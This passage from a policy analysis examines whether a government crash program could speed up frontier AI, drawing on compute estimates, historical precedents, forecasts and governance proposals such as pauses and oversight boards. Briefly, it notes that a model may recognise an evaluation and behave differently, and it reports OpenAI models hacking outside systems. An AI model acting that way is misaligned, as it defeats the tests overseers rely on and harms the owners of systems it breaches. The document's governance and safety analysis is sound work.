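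Her figures imply that algorithms used to supply between half and two-thirds of all progress, with compute supplying the rest. Now that the overall pace of progress has doubled, compute's share has fallen to between a sixth and a quarter. A fivefold increase in training compute, which normally takes a year, would therefore be worth only two or three months of progress at the current pace. That is much less than Epoch's estimate seems to suggest, because a year's lead in compute gives less than a year's lead in capability.

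Extra compute also pays for experiments, which improve algorithms. Cotra assumes that research labor and experiment compute matter equally and that each has diminishing returns:

pace of algorithmic progress = √(labor × experiment compute)

Each quantity is relative to its starting level. Doubling the compute for experiments would raise the pace by about 41 percent, and multiplying it by 4.5, the middle of the range for pooling, would slightly more than double the pace. The same formula can be used to work out how much AI must already be helping. For algorithms to improve two to three times as fast with no more compute for experiments, labor would have to increase four- to ninefold. Cotra raises this to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelvefold.

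If AI already lets a lab's researchers do ten times as much work, a government can add little by hiring more people. It could do more by giving the lab more compute for experiments.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling so far rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute would hold research back, but he thinks a shortage could still do so later. If it does, pooled compute would be more valuable than Cotra's formula implies, though how much more is unclear. He also mentions that some algorithms may work only at large scale, so researchers could not discover them without larger training runs. In the extreme case, all algorithmic progress would depend on growing compute. Time horizons would then rise in step with compute, and a year's worth of extra compute would produce a full year of progress.

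Some steps take time no matter how much compute is available. Berg and Ho warn that developers preparing a much larger run must first do a series of smaller ones to find problems, and suggest that this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. Suppose each generation of models takes twelve months, five of which go to test runs and the main training run, which must be done in sequence. If a program did everything else twice as fast, a generation would take 8.5 months, a compression factor of 1.4. Doing everything else four times as fast would raise the factor only to 1.8.

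The five months could be shortened somewhat, because using more chips can speed up a training run until the chips spend too much time exchanging data. But chips used to finish a run sooner cannot also be used to make the model larger.

A mobilization would also take time to start. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from speeding up further over the next year. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within that year. This is weak evidence for such an early date because it extrapolates from one company's benchmark scores. But if it were even roughly right, about half the time to superintelligence would pass before a program that took six months to organize could begin.

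### Why state control could slow progress

A training run depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run, how to clean the data and when to stop a run that is going badly. Companies with the same compute can therefore progress at quite different speeds. While several compete, the best-run company determines how fast the frontier advances. If a government merges them, that speed depends on a single organization, which may be run no better than the average company was.

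As a rough calculation, suppose management makes the speeds of four laboratories vary by about 20 percent (one standard deviation). The fastest would typically be about 21 percent faster than the average. If compute supplies a quarter of progress, doubling a laboratory's compute for experiments would raise its overall pace by about 31 percent. A merged project of average quality with twice the compute would therefore be only about 8 percent faster than the best private laboratory. With 4.5 times the compute, it would be about 50 percent faster. So the case for a merger depends on the government gathering a great deal of compute.

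Competition also keeps different approaches alive. German officials abandoned centimeter-wave radar, and DARPA paid little attention to neural networks in the 1980s. A single AI project could make the same kind of mistake, with no rivals left to pursue the approach it neglected.

Secrecy would slow the work in other ways. Researchers might have to wait for security clearances, and some who were born abroad might never get them. Others could leave because they objected to military work, lost their shares in a company or disliked the rules. By Cotra's formula, losing a fifth of the research labor would slow algorithmic progress by about 11 percent. The slowdown could be much larger, since the people who can leave most easily are often the ones a project needs most.

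However, AI companies already keep secrets from one another. Anthropic said it redacted METR's report partly to avoid helping other AI developers. If Anthropic's results would save rivals time, the companies are probably repeating one another's work, and a government could speed all of them up by getting them to share. The wartime penicillin program benefited from sharing even though the participating companies withheld some information.

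A mobilization would risk slowing AI development mainly if the state took over the laboratories. The NDRC hired universities and companies and let them choose their own methods, and Warp Speed left the vaccine makers in charge of their own research. An AI program run this way would keep the laboratories' managers and most of their staff. It would also leave most of the compute where it is, so it would gain less from pooling it.

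### China

A Chinese mobilization would face a different bottleneck, the supply of advanced AI chips. The United States and its allies restrict sales to China of the most advanced chips and of the machines needed to make them. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

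China has more room to increase its spending. Apricitas notes that Chinese investment in software and information technology rose by only about 20 percent in a year, from a much lower level than America's. But without more chips, much of the extra money would go to higher prices. The government could pool the chips Chinese companies already own, which might help the country's leading laboratory in the same way as in the United States.

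The ability to make advanced chips without foreign machines would be a larger gain. The hardest machine to replace uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. The Chinese state is backing an effort to build its own, and it also supports chipmakers that use older equipment at a higher cost.

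This effort resembles the historical crash programs more closely than an American AI mobilization would. The machine is known to work, the goal is clear, the state wants the result badly, and private companies alone would have little hope of achieving it soon. ASML shipped its first experimental machines in 2006, and chipmakers began using the technology in mass production around 2019. If Chinese engineers repeated that development with a compression factor of 1.5 to 3, they would reach mass production about four to nine years after their first comparable machine.

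Specialized parts could slow China's effort to build its own lithography machines. ASML depends on mirrors and lasers that very few companies can make, much as the proximity fuze depended on tubes that only one manufacturer could produce both well and in quantity. A Chinese mobilization is therefore unlikely to speed up the country's AI much before 2030. A reasonable guess is a speedup of 1 to 1.3 times over the next three years, and more in the 2030s if the machines work.

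### Low, middle and high estimates

Suppose that the United States begins a mobilization in January 2027, and that without it the leading American laboratory would reach a certain level of capability in 36 months. The three estimates below show how long a mobilized program would take to reach the same level. They all assume that a quarter of current progress comes from growing compute and the rest from better algorithms.

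| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the program | The government merges the laboratories | Companies keep control, share results and pool some compute | Companies keep control, share results and pool almost all compute |
| Compute, relative to the largest laboratory without a program | No useful gain | 2 times | 4.5 times |
| Time lost in setting up | A year at 60 percent of the normal pace | Six months at 75 percent | None, but no gain for three months |
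| Pace after that | Normal | 1.3 times normal | 1.8 times normal |
| Time to reach the goal | 41 months | 29 months | 19 months |
| Time saved | None, with 5 months lost | 7 months | 17 months |
| Compression factor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 |

In the middle case, the program makes 4.5 months of ordinary progress in its first six months. Doubling training compute adds a little over one month. That leaves about 30 months of ordinary progress, which the program covers in 23 months because doubling experiment compute speeds up algorithmic research. The estimate assumes the benefit of sharing results makes up for good ideas becoming harder to find.

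The high case requires much more. The companies would have to give up most of the compute they now sell to customers, and the government would have to organize the program within three months. Both the middle and high cases assume that war does not interrupt the supply of chips from Taiwan.

The middle estimate is well below the best guess of 2 from the historical record, mainly because private companies are already doing much of what a crash program would do. It could be too low if compute for experiments becomes the main bottleneck, since pooling compute would then help more, or too high if the laboratories' own share of the world's compute grows quickly before a program begins. A mobilization has perhaps a one in four chance of slowing the leading laboratory down and a one in ten chance of speeding it up by more than the high estimate.

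A seven-month gain matters more when progress is fast. If time horizons keep doubling about every four months, a program seven months ahead could have models that handle tasks more than three times as long as its unassisted rivals' models can. With a 17-month gain, the tasks would be about 19 times as long.

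## How a possible mobilization should change AI forecasts

Forecasters should adjust for a possible mobilization only in proportion to the chance that it happens. The start date also matters, because a program can speed up only the work that remains when it begins.

### How often the government has led

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, collected 35 technologies developed in the United States and worked out which of them the federal government had led. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) sets a strict test. The government must have decided when development started and stopped, and it must also have acquired the result. IAPS drew the technologies from five existing lists:

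| Category | What it includes | Share led by the government |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects | Projects that cost more than 0.1 percent of GDP | 78 percent |
| Ambitious technologies | Technologies that a serious scientific field had set out to build | 63 percent |
| Dual-use technologies | Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses | 57 percent |
| General-purpose technologies | Technologies with many uses across the whole economy | 40 percent |
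| Past AI systems | Historically significant American models with over 1,000 citations | 23 percent |

A simple model that weights every category equally gives a 59 percent chance of a government-led AI project, with a 90 percent interval from 21 to 88 percent. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which category fits AI best. AI now costs enough to count as a megaproject, but governments usually lead megaprojects because nobody else can pay for them, and companies are already paying for AI. Past AI systems are probably the better guide, although most were far cheaper and less important to the military.

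In a separate count of important innovations since 1886, the US government had controlled 28 percent of them. The share was 35 percent during the world wars and the Cold War and 19 percent at other times. Critics objected to the loose coding of "control". The airplane counted as private because the Wright brothers invented it, though American aircraft makers worked for the government throughout the Second World War. The decoding of the human genome also counted as outside government control, though the government had started the project and paid for much of it.

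The criticism is fair, and both counts are also weak evidence here because they measure who controlled a technology rather than whether a government sped it up. The US government led the development of the internet's forerunner without a crash program. Operation Warp Speed was a crash program, but it would probably fail the IAPS test because the companies ran their own research.

### What experts and markets expect

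IAPS also asked six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy about an AI system that would make research on algorithms ten times as fast. Assuming that an American developer builds one by the end of 2035, they gave an average chance of 34 percent that the first would come from a government-led project (40 percent among the experts and 28 percent among the forecasters). They thought the most likely form was a consortium of several laboratories, at 14 percent. Eight of the eleven raised their estimates slightly because of the base rates.

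Four participants said such a system might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government had acted. If they are right, a forecaster who expects fast progress should put a lower chance on a mobilization happening in time.

Online forecasters and traders have estimated the chance that the government will take control of an AI company or project. Their questions have different deadlines, so the last column gives each estimate as a chance per year.

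| Source and date | Question | Chance | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, November 2025 | Control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | 20 percent | 7 percent |
| Manifold, February 2026 | Control of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 | 21 percent | 6 percent |
| Kalshi, June 2026 | Operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | 40 percent | 13 percent |

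The first figure comes from Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), which had 82 forecasters. The Kalshi price should carry less weight, because Octagon AI reports that traders had exchanged only 419 contracts. That price had been 37 percent in March, according to PredictMarketCap (2026).

Traders in Manifold's market *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* put the chance at 37 percent in November 2024 and 21 percent in February 2026. The shorter time left before the deadline would by itself have lowered it to about 30 percent, so the rest of the fall suggests that traders had come to think a takeover less likely.

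These figures are only a rough guide to the chance of a mobilization, because a government could seize a laboratory to stop its work, or mobilize the industry without seizing anything. Over four years, the Metaculus and Manifold rates imply a chance of 22 to 25 percent. A reasonable estimate is a 20 percent chance that the United States begins a mobilization for frontier AI by the end of 2030, though anything from 10 to 35 percent is defensible.

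### What Washington has done so far

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every intellectual task. Congress has not funded one.

A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission. His order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". But according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), the mission aims to use AI to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. That would help researchers in other fields more than it would speed up frontier AI.

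The budget is small as well. IFP's *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission* reports $320 million in awards and another $294 million on offer, most of it from the department's regular funds. The large cloud companies spend that much on equipment and buildings in less than six hours. For fiscal 2027 the department also requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers, according to FedScoop, but its request for the Office of Science was 13 percent below the previous year's budget. The mission resembles a crash program more in its pace than in its funding. Its head meets the directors of the 17 national laboratories every week and told FedScoop that he wanted a tempo "where every week matters".

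In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to improve cyber defense with AI and to develop classified tests of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). In September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). The accord is voluntary (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact with four layers of controls and auditing and a vague reference to future laws.

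None of these steps amounts to a mobilization. The commission only made a recommendation, and the Genesis Mission directs mainly the government's own laboratories. The accord leaves the companies to set their own goals and police themselves. Officials invoke the Manhattan Project so often that forecasters should give those comparisons less weight than budgets and legal orders for chips and power.

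### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction of an American AI crash program. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that the mood in Washington would turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

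His deadline has not passed, but events so far are evidence against his forecast. The laboratories are still rivals and have plenty of private money. Basu reports that Anthropic is planning a stock market listing that could value it at more than $2 trillion, and that OpenAI is seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

Aschenbrenner expected frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems, to help bring the government in. According to Basu, OpenAI's models began hacking outside systems, and Washington responded to the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet with the September accord. The best evidence against Aschenbrenner's forecast is that the government chose self-regulation after events similar to those he described.

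Aschenbrenner would reply that governments seem inactive until they suddenly act. In early 2020, the United States went within weeks from dismissing COVID-19 to shutting down and appropriating more than a tenth of GDP. The history of crash programs supports him, since the Navy proposed a faster Polaris schedule less than three weeks after Sputnik. But turning a decision into a program can take much longer. Roosevelt approved full-scale atomic plants more than 14 months after telling Vannevar Bush to move as fast as possible. A project like the one Aschenbrenner described has perhaps a one in ten chance of being under way by the end of 2028.

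### How to tell that a big push would work

A government can buy speed only if the remaining work responds to money. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), Levin and Maas asked how we could tell when AGI is one Manhattan Project away. They use "runway" for the final stretch, when the main discoveries have been made and the remaining work is mostly engineering. A field reaches the runway when its problem has enough "surface area", meaning that many teams can work on separate parts at once.

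Even if the United States had spent 40 percent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably not have had an atomic bomb by 1935. Nobody had yet divided the problem into tasks such as enriching uranium, so nobody would have known where to spend the money.

In 2020, Levin and Maas thought the runway was probably still ahead, though it might already have begun, or might never come if AGI depended on one last sudden discovery. They proposed six signs to watch. The last column of the table below gives a rough judgment of each as of December 2026.

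| Sign | Why it matters | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly defined sub-problems | Planners know what to fund | Partial, since nobody has a complete list of what AGI still needs |
| A known relation between inputs and results | Planners can estimate what more compute would buy | Good for many benchmarks, poor for research judgment |
| Progress depends on capital | Money buys chips more reliably than ideas | Mixed, since better algorithms supply most of the current progress |
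| Several approaches can run in parallel | One failure does not stop the work | Fairly strong, with several competing laboratories |
| Fast feedback | Teams can correct mistakes quickly | Fast for code and mathematics, slow for open-ended research |
| Behavior of companies and governments | They may know things outsiders do not | Companies are spending heavily, but governments are not |

The last sign has changed most since 2020, when no AI laboratory had raised even a few billion dollars a year. Levin and Maas took that as evidence that the field had not reached the runway. If AI has reached it since, companies are already making an intense effort of their own. Levin and Maas defined a Manhattan-scale effort as one 10 to 100 times larger than existing projects, which only a few rich states could afford. Ten times what the large cloud companies now spend would be over $9 trillion a year,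 or almost a third of American GDP.

Levin and Maas also warn that governments' incentives could change abruptly. A government that believes it can sprint to AGI will suspect that its rival can too, and may start before it is sure. It may also be wrong that a sprint would work, as Levin and Maas think DARPA was when it started Strategic Computing in 1983. The chance of a mobilization could therefore jump within months, and the program might still begin too early to help.

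### A worked forecast

Suppose that four years of work remain at the ordinary pace, and that a mobilization would raise the pace by a factor of 1.5. Then:

years saved = (years remaining − years until the program starts) × (1 − 1/1.5)

A program that starts at once finishes the work in 2.7 years and saves 1.3. If the chance of a mobilization is 20 percent, the average forecast moves by a fifth of that, or about 0.3 years. Each year of delay removes a quarter of the gain:

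| Program starts | Time to finish | Time saved | Average shift at a 20 percent chance | Chance of finishing within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 2.7 years | 1.3 years | 0.27 years | 19 percent |
| After 1 year | 3.0 years | 1.0 years | 0.20 years | 12 percent |
| After 2 years | 3.3 years | 0.7 years | 0.13 years | 5 percent |
| After 3 years | 3.7 years | 0.3 years | 0.07 years | 2 percent |

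The last column includes the 80 percent chance that no mobilization happens and treats the four years as uncertain, with a standard deviation of six months. With no chance of mobilization, the probability of finishing within three years would be 2 percent. A 20 percent chance of an immediate mobilization raises it to 19 percent, although the average finishing time falls by only three months. The date by which the forecaster sees a one in ten chance of success moves about eight months earlier. People who must prepare for early arrival should therefore give a possible mobilization much more weight than the change in the average suggests.

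That holds only for someone fairly sure how much work remains. In June 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system was February 2033, with a range from March 2029 to June 2041. When a forecast is that wide, a 20 percent chance of an immediate mobilization brings each date forward by roughly 8 percent of the time left until it. The median would move by about six months, but the early end by only about two. A program that began in 2028 would hardly affect the early end.

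For most forecasts, a shift of even 0.3 years is too large. Spreading the 20 percent evenly over the four years is more realistic and cuts the average shift to 0.13 years, or about seven weeks. If the mobilization speeds up work by a factor of only 1.2, the middle estimate for a program starting now, the shift is less than four weeks.

The calculation assumes that the ordinary pace stays constant, but AI is already speeding up AI research. If the ordinary pace doubled every year, more of the work would be done near the end of the four years. An immediate mobilization would then save about six months instead of sixteen, and one that started after two years would save five. So if progress accelerates, mobilization saves less time, but delaying it makes less difference.

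Some published forecasts may already allow for a government program, and adjusting those would count it twice. For forecasts that don't, the 20 percent should change with events. If Congress appropriated hundreds of billions of dollars for frontier AI, or the government gave one project first claim on chips, a forecaster should apply most of the time saved for that start date instead of a fifth.

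## What the record means for governing an AI crash program

A government considering a mobilization for AI has to decide who would run it, what could stop it, and whether speed is the right goal. Some people want a national project, some want the state to support private companies, and others oppose a race.

### The case for each approach

The case for a national project rests on security as much as on speed. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* and concluded that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory. If so, going faster mainly gives China better models to steal. Companies have weak incentives to fix this alone. As IFP argued in a 2025 proposal, they bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. Harris and Harris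 want a new data center with security built in from the start, because it is hard to add later.

History supports their account of the problem more strongly than their proposed solution. The Army guarded the Manhattan Project closely, yet Soviet spies learned enough to shorten the Soviet bomb program by one to two years. A state can vet staff and catch spies better than a company can, but gathering the most valuable work in one project gives spies a single target.

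Supporters of private companies look to other precedents. Hamiltonian Journal's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition* proposes a consortium modeled partly on SEMATECH, which the United States set up in the 1980s when Japan was taking over the chip market. Fourteen chip companies and the Defense Department split its $200 million yearly budget evenly. The companies set the research agenda, and the consortium could not sell chips. In 1994 its board voted to give up federal money. The AI consortium would speed up power connections and pay for shared research on testing and safety, and Congress would have to renew it every five years.

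In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye asked the government to set goals and tests, coordinate computing power and protect the laboratories. He was certain that within a year this would produce an AI that makes AI research ten times as fast.

The NDRC and Warp Speed both left research to their contractors, which is evidence for this approach to organization. But the record doesn't support Laye's certainty, because Warp Speed did little to hasten the first vaccine in an industry that was already hurrying.

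Opponents of a race argue that getting advanced AI sooner is harmful if nobody yet knows how to control it. Some want an international halt to work on superintelligence until researchers can show that it is safe. Others want the ability to slow down. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the tools needed to "pace" automated AI research. IFP responded that August by suggesting danger thresholds set in advance. If research crossed one, companies would have incentives to shift people and chips to safety work or to spreading the use of existing models.

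The historical record covers only attempts to go faster, so it offers little evidence on whether a pause would hold. It does show that a program under way is hard to stop, even after the original reason for it is gone.

### Races against rivals who were not racing

The United States began its bomb program because it feared a German bomb. Germany's army gave up the idea in early 1942, months before Roosevelt approved full-scale plants. By December 1944 the Allies knew that Germany had no viable project, but *The Nuclear Road Not Taken* (Makhijani, 2025) points out that the Americans sped up their own.

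Only one scientist, the physicist Joseph Rotblat, left the project for that reason. According to IEER's *Always the Target*, officials barred him from discussing his decision with his colleagues. His colleagues also did not know that officials had considered Germany as a first target in May 1943 and apparently rejected it.

Critics of an AI race see a pattern here. The missile gap of the late 1950s was also an illusion. In the 1970s the Soviet Union built a huge biological weapons program partly because it assumed that the United States was secretly continuing the one President Nixon had ended. The critics fear that the United States will race against a Chinese project that does not exist. Doing so would produce dangerous systems sooner, before the safety problems were solved, and might provoke China into starting the project that Americans had feared.

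Defenders of the bomb program reply that nobody could have known earlier. German scientists had discovered fission, and in mid-1942 their reactor experiments were roughly level with the American ones. If the Americans had wrongly assumed that Germany was not trying to build a bomb, Hitler might have had the only one. Makhijani himself calls the original fear legitimate. Intelligence estimates can also understate a rival's progress. Many American officials expected the Soviet Union to take much longer than the four years it needed to build a bomb.

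This is a good defense of starting the program but a poor defense of continuing it through the last seven months before the first test. By then the bomb had other purposes. Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop* reports that General Groves recalled Roosevelt saying on 30 December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge, that he was willing to use it to make Germany surrender. Groves had an interest in how people remembered the program, but the story is plausible. It suggests that better intelligence about Germany would not by itself have stopped the work.

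The comparison with AI is imperfect because China is plainly a competitor. The Hamiltonian Journal notes that Chinese models have gone from years behind American ones to months behind, and that in 2025 Beijing set up a $138 billion investment fund that covers frontier AI. But strong companies and a large fund are not a state sprint for superintelligence, and China's shortage of chips would slow such a sprint.

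A government that starts a program under this uncertainty should set dates on which it must decide again whether to continue, and it needs good information for those decisions. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to create a joint organization to track Chinese AI and warn of imminent risks. That would cost very little compared with a mobilization. The program's senior scientists should also receive the findings, because in 1944 their counterparts could not weigh evidence that their superiors withheld.

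### Which checks survive haste

Past programs tended to keep the checks that protected the program itself. The fuze designers limited bursts at the muzzle to keep the gunners' trust, and the vaccine makers kept their large final trials because regulators and the public demanded them. Programs were more willing to drop a check when the harm would fall on other people or appear only later. Malaria researchers experimented on psychiatric patients who could not consent, and Hanford's managers put off dealing with their radioactive waste.

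The pattern has exceptions. Skipping the uranium pilot plants, for example, hurt mainly the project itself. Still, the pattern suggests that managers of a rushed AI program would test whether a model did its job and whether spies could steal it. They would have less reason to spend weeks testing for dangers to outsiders.

Three of the main safety steps for AI take serial time, though for different reasons:

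- **Evaluation** measures what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Developers can run millions of automated tests at once, so numbers are less of a problem than they were for the fuze engineers. The difficulty is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently in it.
- **Red-teaming** means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. More attackers find more of them, but after each repair they have to attack again.
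- **Staged release** gives a model to a few users before everyone else. Some faults appear only after weeks of real use, as rare side effects of the vaccines did.

These steps could use up much of the time a crash program saves. Suppose a program cuts the time for a generation of models from twelve months to 8.5. Adding four safety reviews of two weeks each raises the total to about 10.3 months, so the reviews take up slightly more than half of the time saved. Developers could overlap some of the reviews with training by testing unfinished versions, much as the vaccine makers overlapped their trials. But later training changes a model's behavior, so they would have to repeat the most important tests at the end.

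### Safety features for a centralized project

The most detailed plan for building such checks into a single government project comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She takes no position on whether the government should start one, and proposes seven features:

| Feature | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Technical staff report dangerous abilities to the project's leaders, with an emergency channel and protection for dissenters |
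| Pauses | Anyone on the technical staff can halt a training run, but a longer halt needs more senior approval |
| Board | Civilian experts, with legal authority from Congress, approve or reject major steps |
| Audit and risk monitoring | A team separate from the people managing the risks estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage |
| Geopolitics division | Specialists track rivals' progress and plan for theft, attack or negotiations |
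| Verification project | Engineers develop ways to check compliance with an international agreement |
| Automated research plan | The board limits what AI systems may do in developing their successors |

Reports would be due at regular intervals, whenever a model showed an ability on a predefined list, and whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a certain factor. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's rules required new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. A mobilization could increase compute too quickly for rules written for gradual growth. For example, a program that pooled chips and trained a model with 4.5 times the compute would trigger two rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule, one under Anthropic's and none under Google DeepMind's.

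The pause system has four checkpoints: before the main training, after it, before staff use the model internally, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. At each one, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing is safe. They could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that nobody can yet write a full safety case for a model much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses are likely.

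Other dangerous industries already use several of these devices. Any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop it, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sends technical dissents to a three-person panel. A dissenter can stay anonymous by having someone else present the case. In its first year, the government's emergency channel for urgent intelligence cut the time to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour. Rotblat's silence and the fear among Iraq's centrifuge engineers show why dissent needs protection.

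The plan's weak point is the board. Leaders who believe that a rival is about to win will press it to approve each step, and Congress could change its powers. Halting a national project is also riskier for an engineer than stopping a car assembly line, because the engineer may be accused of helping the enemy. The board would be more likely to resist pressure if its members had fixed terms and could see the same intelligence about rivals as the president.

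The federal government has so far adopted only parts of this. In October 2026, President Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is building a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents, and has ordered a study of AI risks. Its members discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July, would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving models they use only internally.

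### Who would control a single project

A merged project would put the most capable AI under one chain of command. Harris and Harris recognize the danger and want safeguards analogous to those for nuclear weapons, so that no single person could use the technology unchecked. But nuclear safeguards are a poor model for this. Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that the American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and that most Americans are uncomfortable with this.

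Formal authority over a secret program also means little if the people running it control what their superiors know. The historian Alex Wellerstein disputes the usual account that President Truman weighed the atomic bomb against an invasion of Japan and chose the bomb. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard, 2025) summarizes his argument that Truman took no part in the decision to use the bomb and did not fully understand the one major decision he did make. Outsiders had even less influence. *The Nation* (2025) recounts the objection that wartime secrecy denied the public any chance to deliberate.

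Private AI development can also concentrate power. Gibbons notes that the heads of a few companies already make decisions that could affect millions of people. IFP warns that if AI research speeds up, the models a company keeps for itself could become far more capable than those it sells, which would give it great economic power. In a state project, however, the people in control of the AI would also command the police and the armed forces.

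Hastings-Woodhouse makes the good argument that a single project could set one standard for pausing. Competing companies are tempted to relax their standards, and she notes that Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was overtaking it. A single project would also give a government fewer sites to guard.

Running several projects instead of one makes it easier to find and correct mistakes. Laboratories can check each other's results. Nobody corrected the German measurement that wrongly ruled out graphite for reactors. Researchers who lose confidence in their managers can take their knowledge to a competitor, but Rotblat could only leave the Manhattan Project. With several projects, no director could decide alone how the country's most capable AI would behave.

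Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He argues it would be more legitimate and less open to misuse than a project run by one country or one large company. Allies could act as a check, but getting several governments to agree on each step would slow down a program meant to save time.

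Keeping several laboratories under one set of binding rules for pausing would preserve most of the advantages of both arrangements. The White House accord cannot do this because it is voluntary.

### What outsiders could see, and how long a lead would last

Rivals and regulators would notice some parts of a mobilization much sooner than others:

| Sign | Who could notice it | How easy it is to hide |
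|---|---|---|
| Very large chip orders | Chipmakers, their suppliers and export officials | Hard |
| New data centers and power plants | Anyone with satellite images, and local utilities | Hard |
| Existing chips moved from customers to training | Customers who lose capacity or pay more | Fairly easy at first |
| Leading researchers moving or going silent | Colleagues, competitors and recruiters | Fairly hard |
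| Better algorithms | Almost nobody outside the project | Easy |

Belfield is optimistic about detection because so few companies supply frontier AI. Many steps in making its chips depend on only one to three companies, while each of the controlled nuclear goods he compares them with has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He also describes a way to check on chips in use without revealing their work to the auditor. The auditor sends a coded puzzle to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported training run.

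Chip orders and building sites would give the best warning of a program that relied on new construction. But the fastest gain available to the United States comes from pooling chips that companies already own, which satellite images wouldn't reveal because the buildings would look the same. Customers would probably notice within weeks, when AI services became slower or more expensive. Silence among researchers is a weaker sign than it used to be. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because their journals had stopped publishing on fission, but today's AI companies already keep most of their methods secret.

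The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. An AI lead would probably be much shorter because a rival can copy a trained model. The model's weights, the numbers that training produces, fit on ordinary storage devices. Suppose Chinese laboratories are six months behind and a mobilization saves the United States seven months, the middle estimate for a program starting in January 2027. If China's pace does not change, the lead grows to 13 months. A theft of the finished weights would erase nearly all of it. Better security might therefore protect more lead time than a crash program would add, and it would not make dangerous systems arrive sooner.

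### Crash programs for safety and defense

The same methods could serve to make AI safer. Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) was an early call for this, and more specific proposals have followed. Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* suggests a body that would pay for research on controlling AI and send emergency warnings to the White House. Whether such programs would succeed depends on the problem:

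| Problem | Clear goal? | Known science? | One main customer? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights from foreign states | Yes, since friendly attackers can test it | Mostly | Possibly the government | Britain's radar network |
| Checking how chips are used | Fairly clear | Partly | Governments that sign an agreement | Proximity fuze |
| Vaccines against engineered viruses | Yes, once the virus is known | Often | The government | COVID-19 vaccines |
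| Repairing flaws in widely used software | Yes, for each flaw | Yes | No, since users are scattered | Distributing those vaccines |
| Finding hidden behavior in models | Partly | Partly | A few developers | Search for malaria drugs |
| Controlling AI far more capable than people | No agreed test | No | None yet | Cancer campaign |

Protecting model weights has most of the features of the successful programs. IFP's 2025 proposal calls for a two- to three-year national sprint toward "Security Level 5", a standard meant to withstand the most capable states. Government teams would attack the systems every quarter to test the defenses. The government would pay first for small prototype data centers and then for full-scale ones, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. If the sprint achieved the typical compression factor of 2, it would accomplish what normally takes four to six years. It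 would have to begin before a crisis, because otherwise a mobilization could fill existing data centers with models that nobody could protect.

Tools for checking how chips are used are a good second candidate. They would make an agreement to slow down more practical and help a government judge whether a rival was speeding up its AI development. IFP wants the government and industry to build a data center whose use outsiders could fully verify. As with the fuze, engineers understand the principle but have yet to make equipment that works reliably against an opponent.

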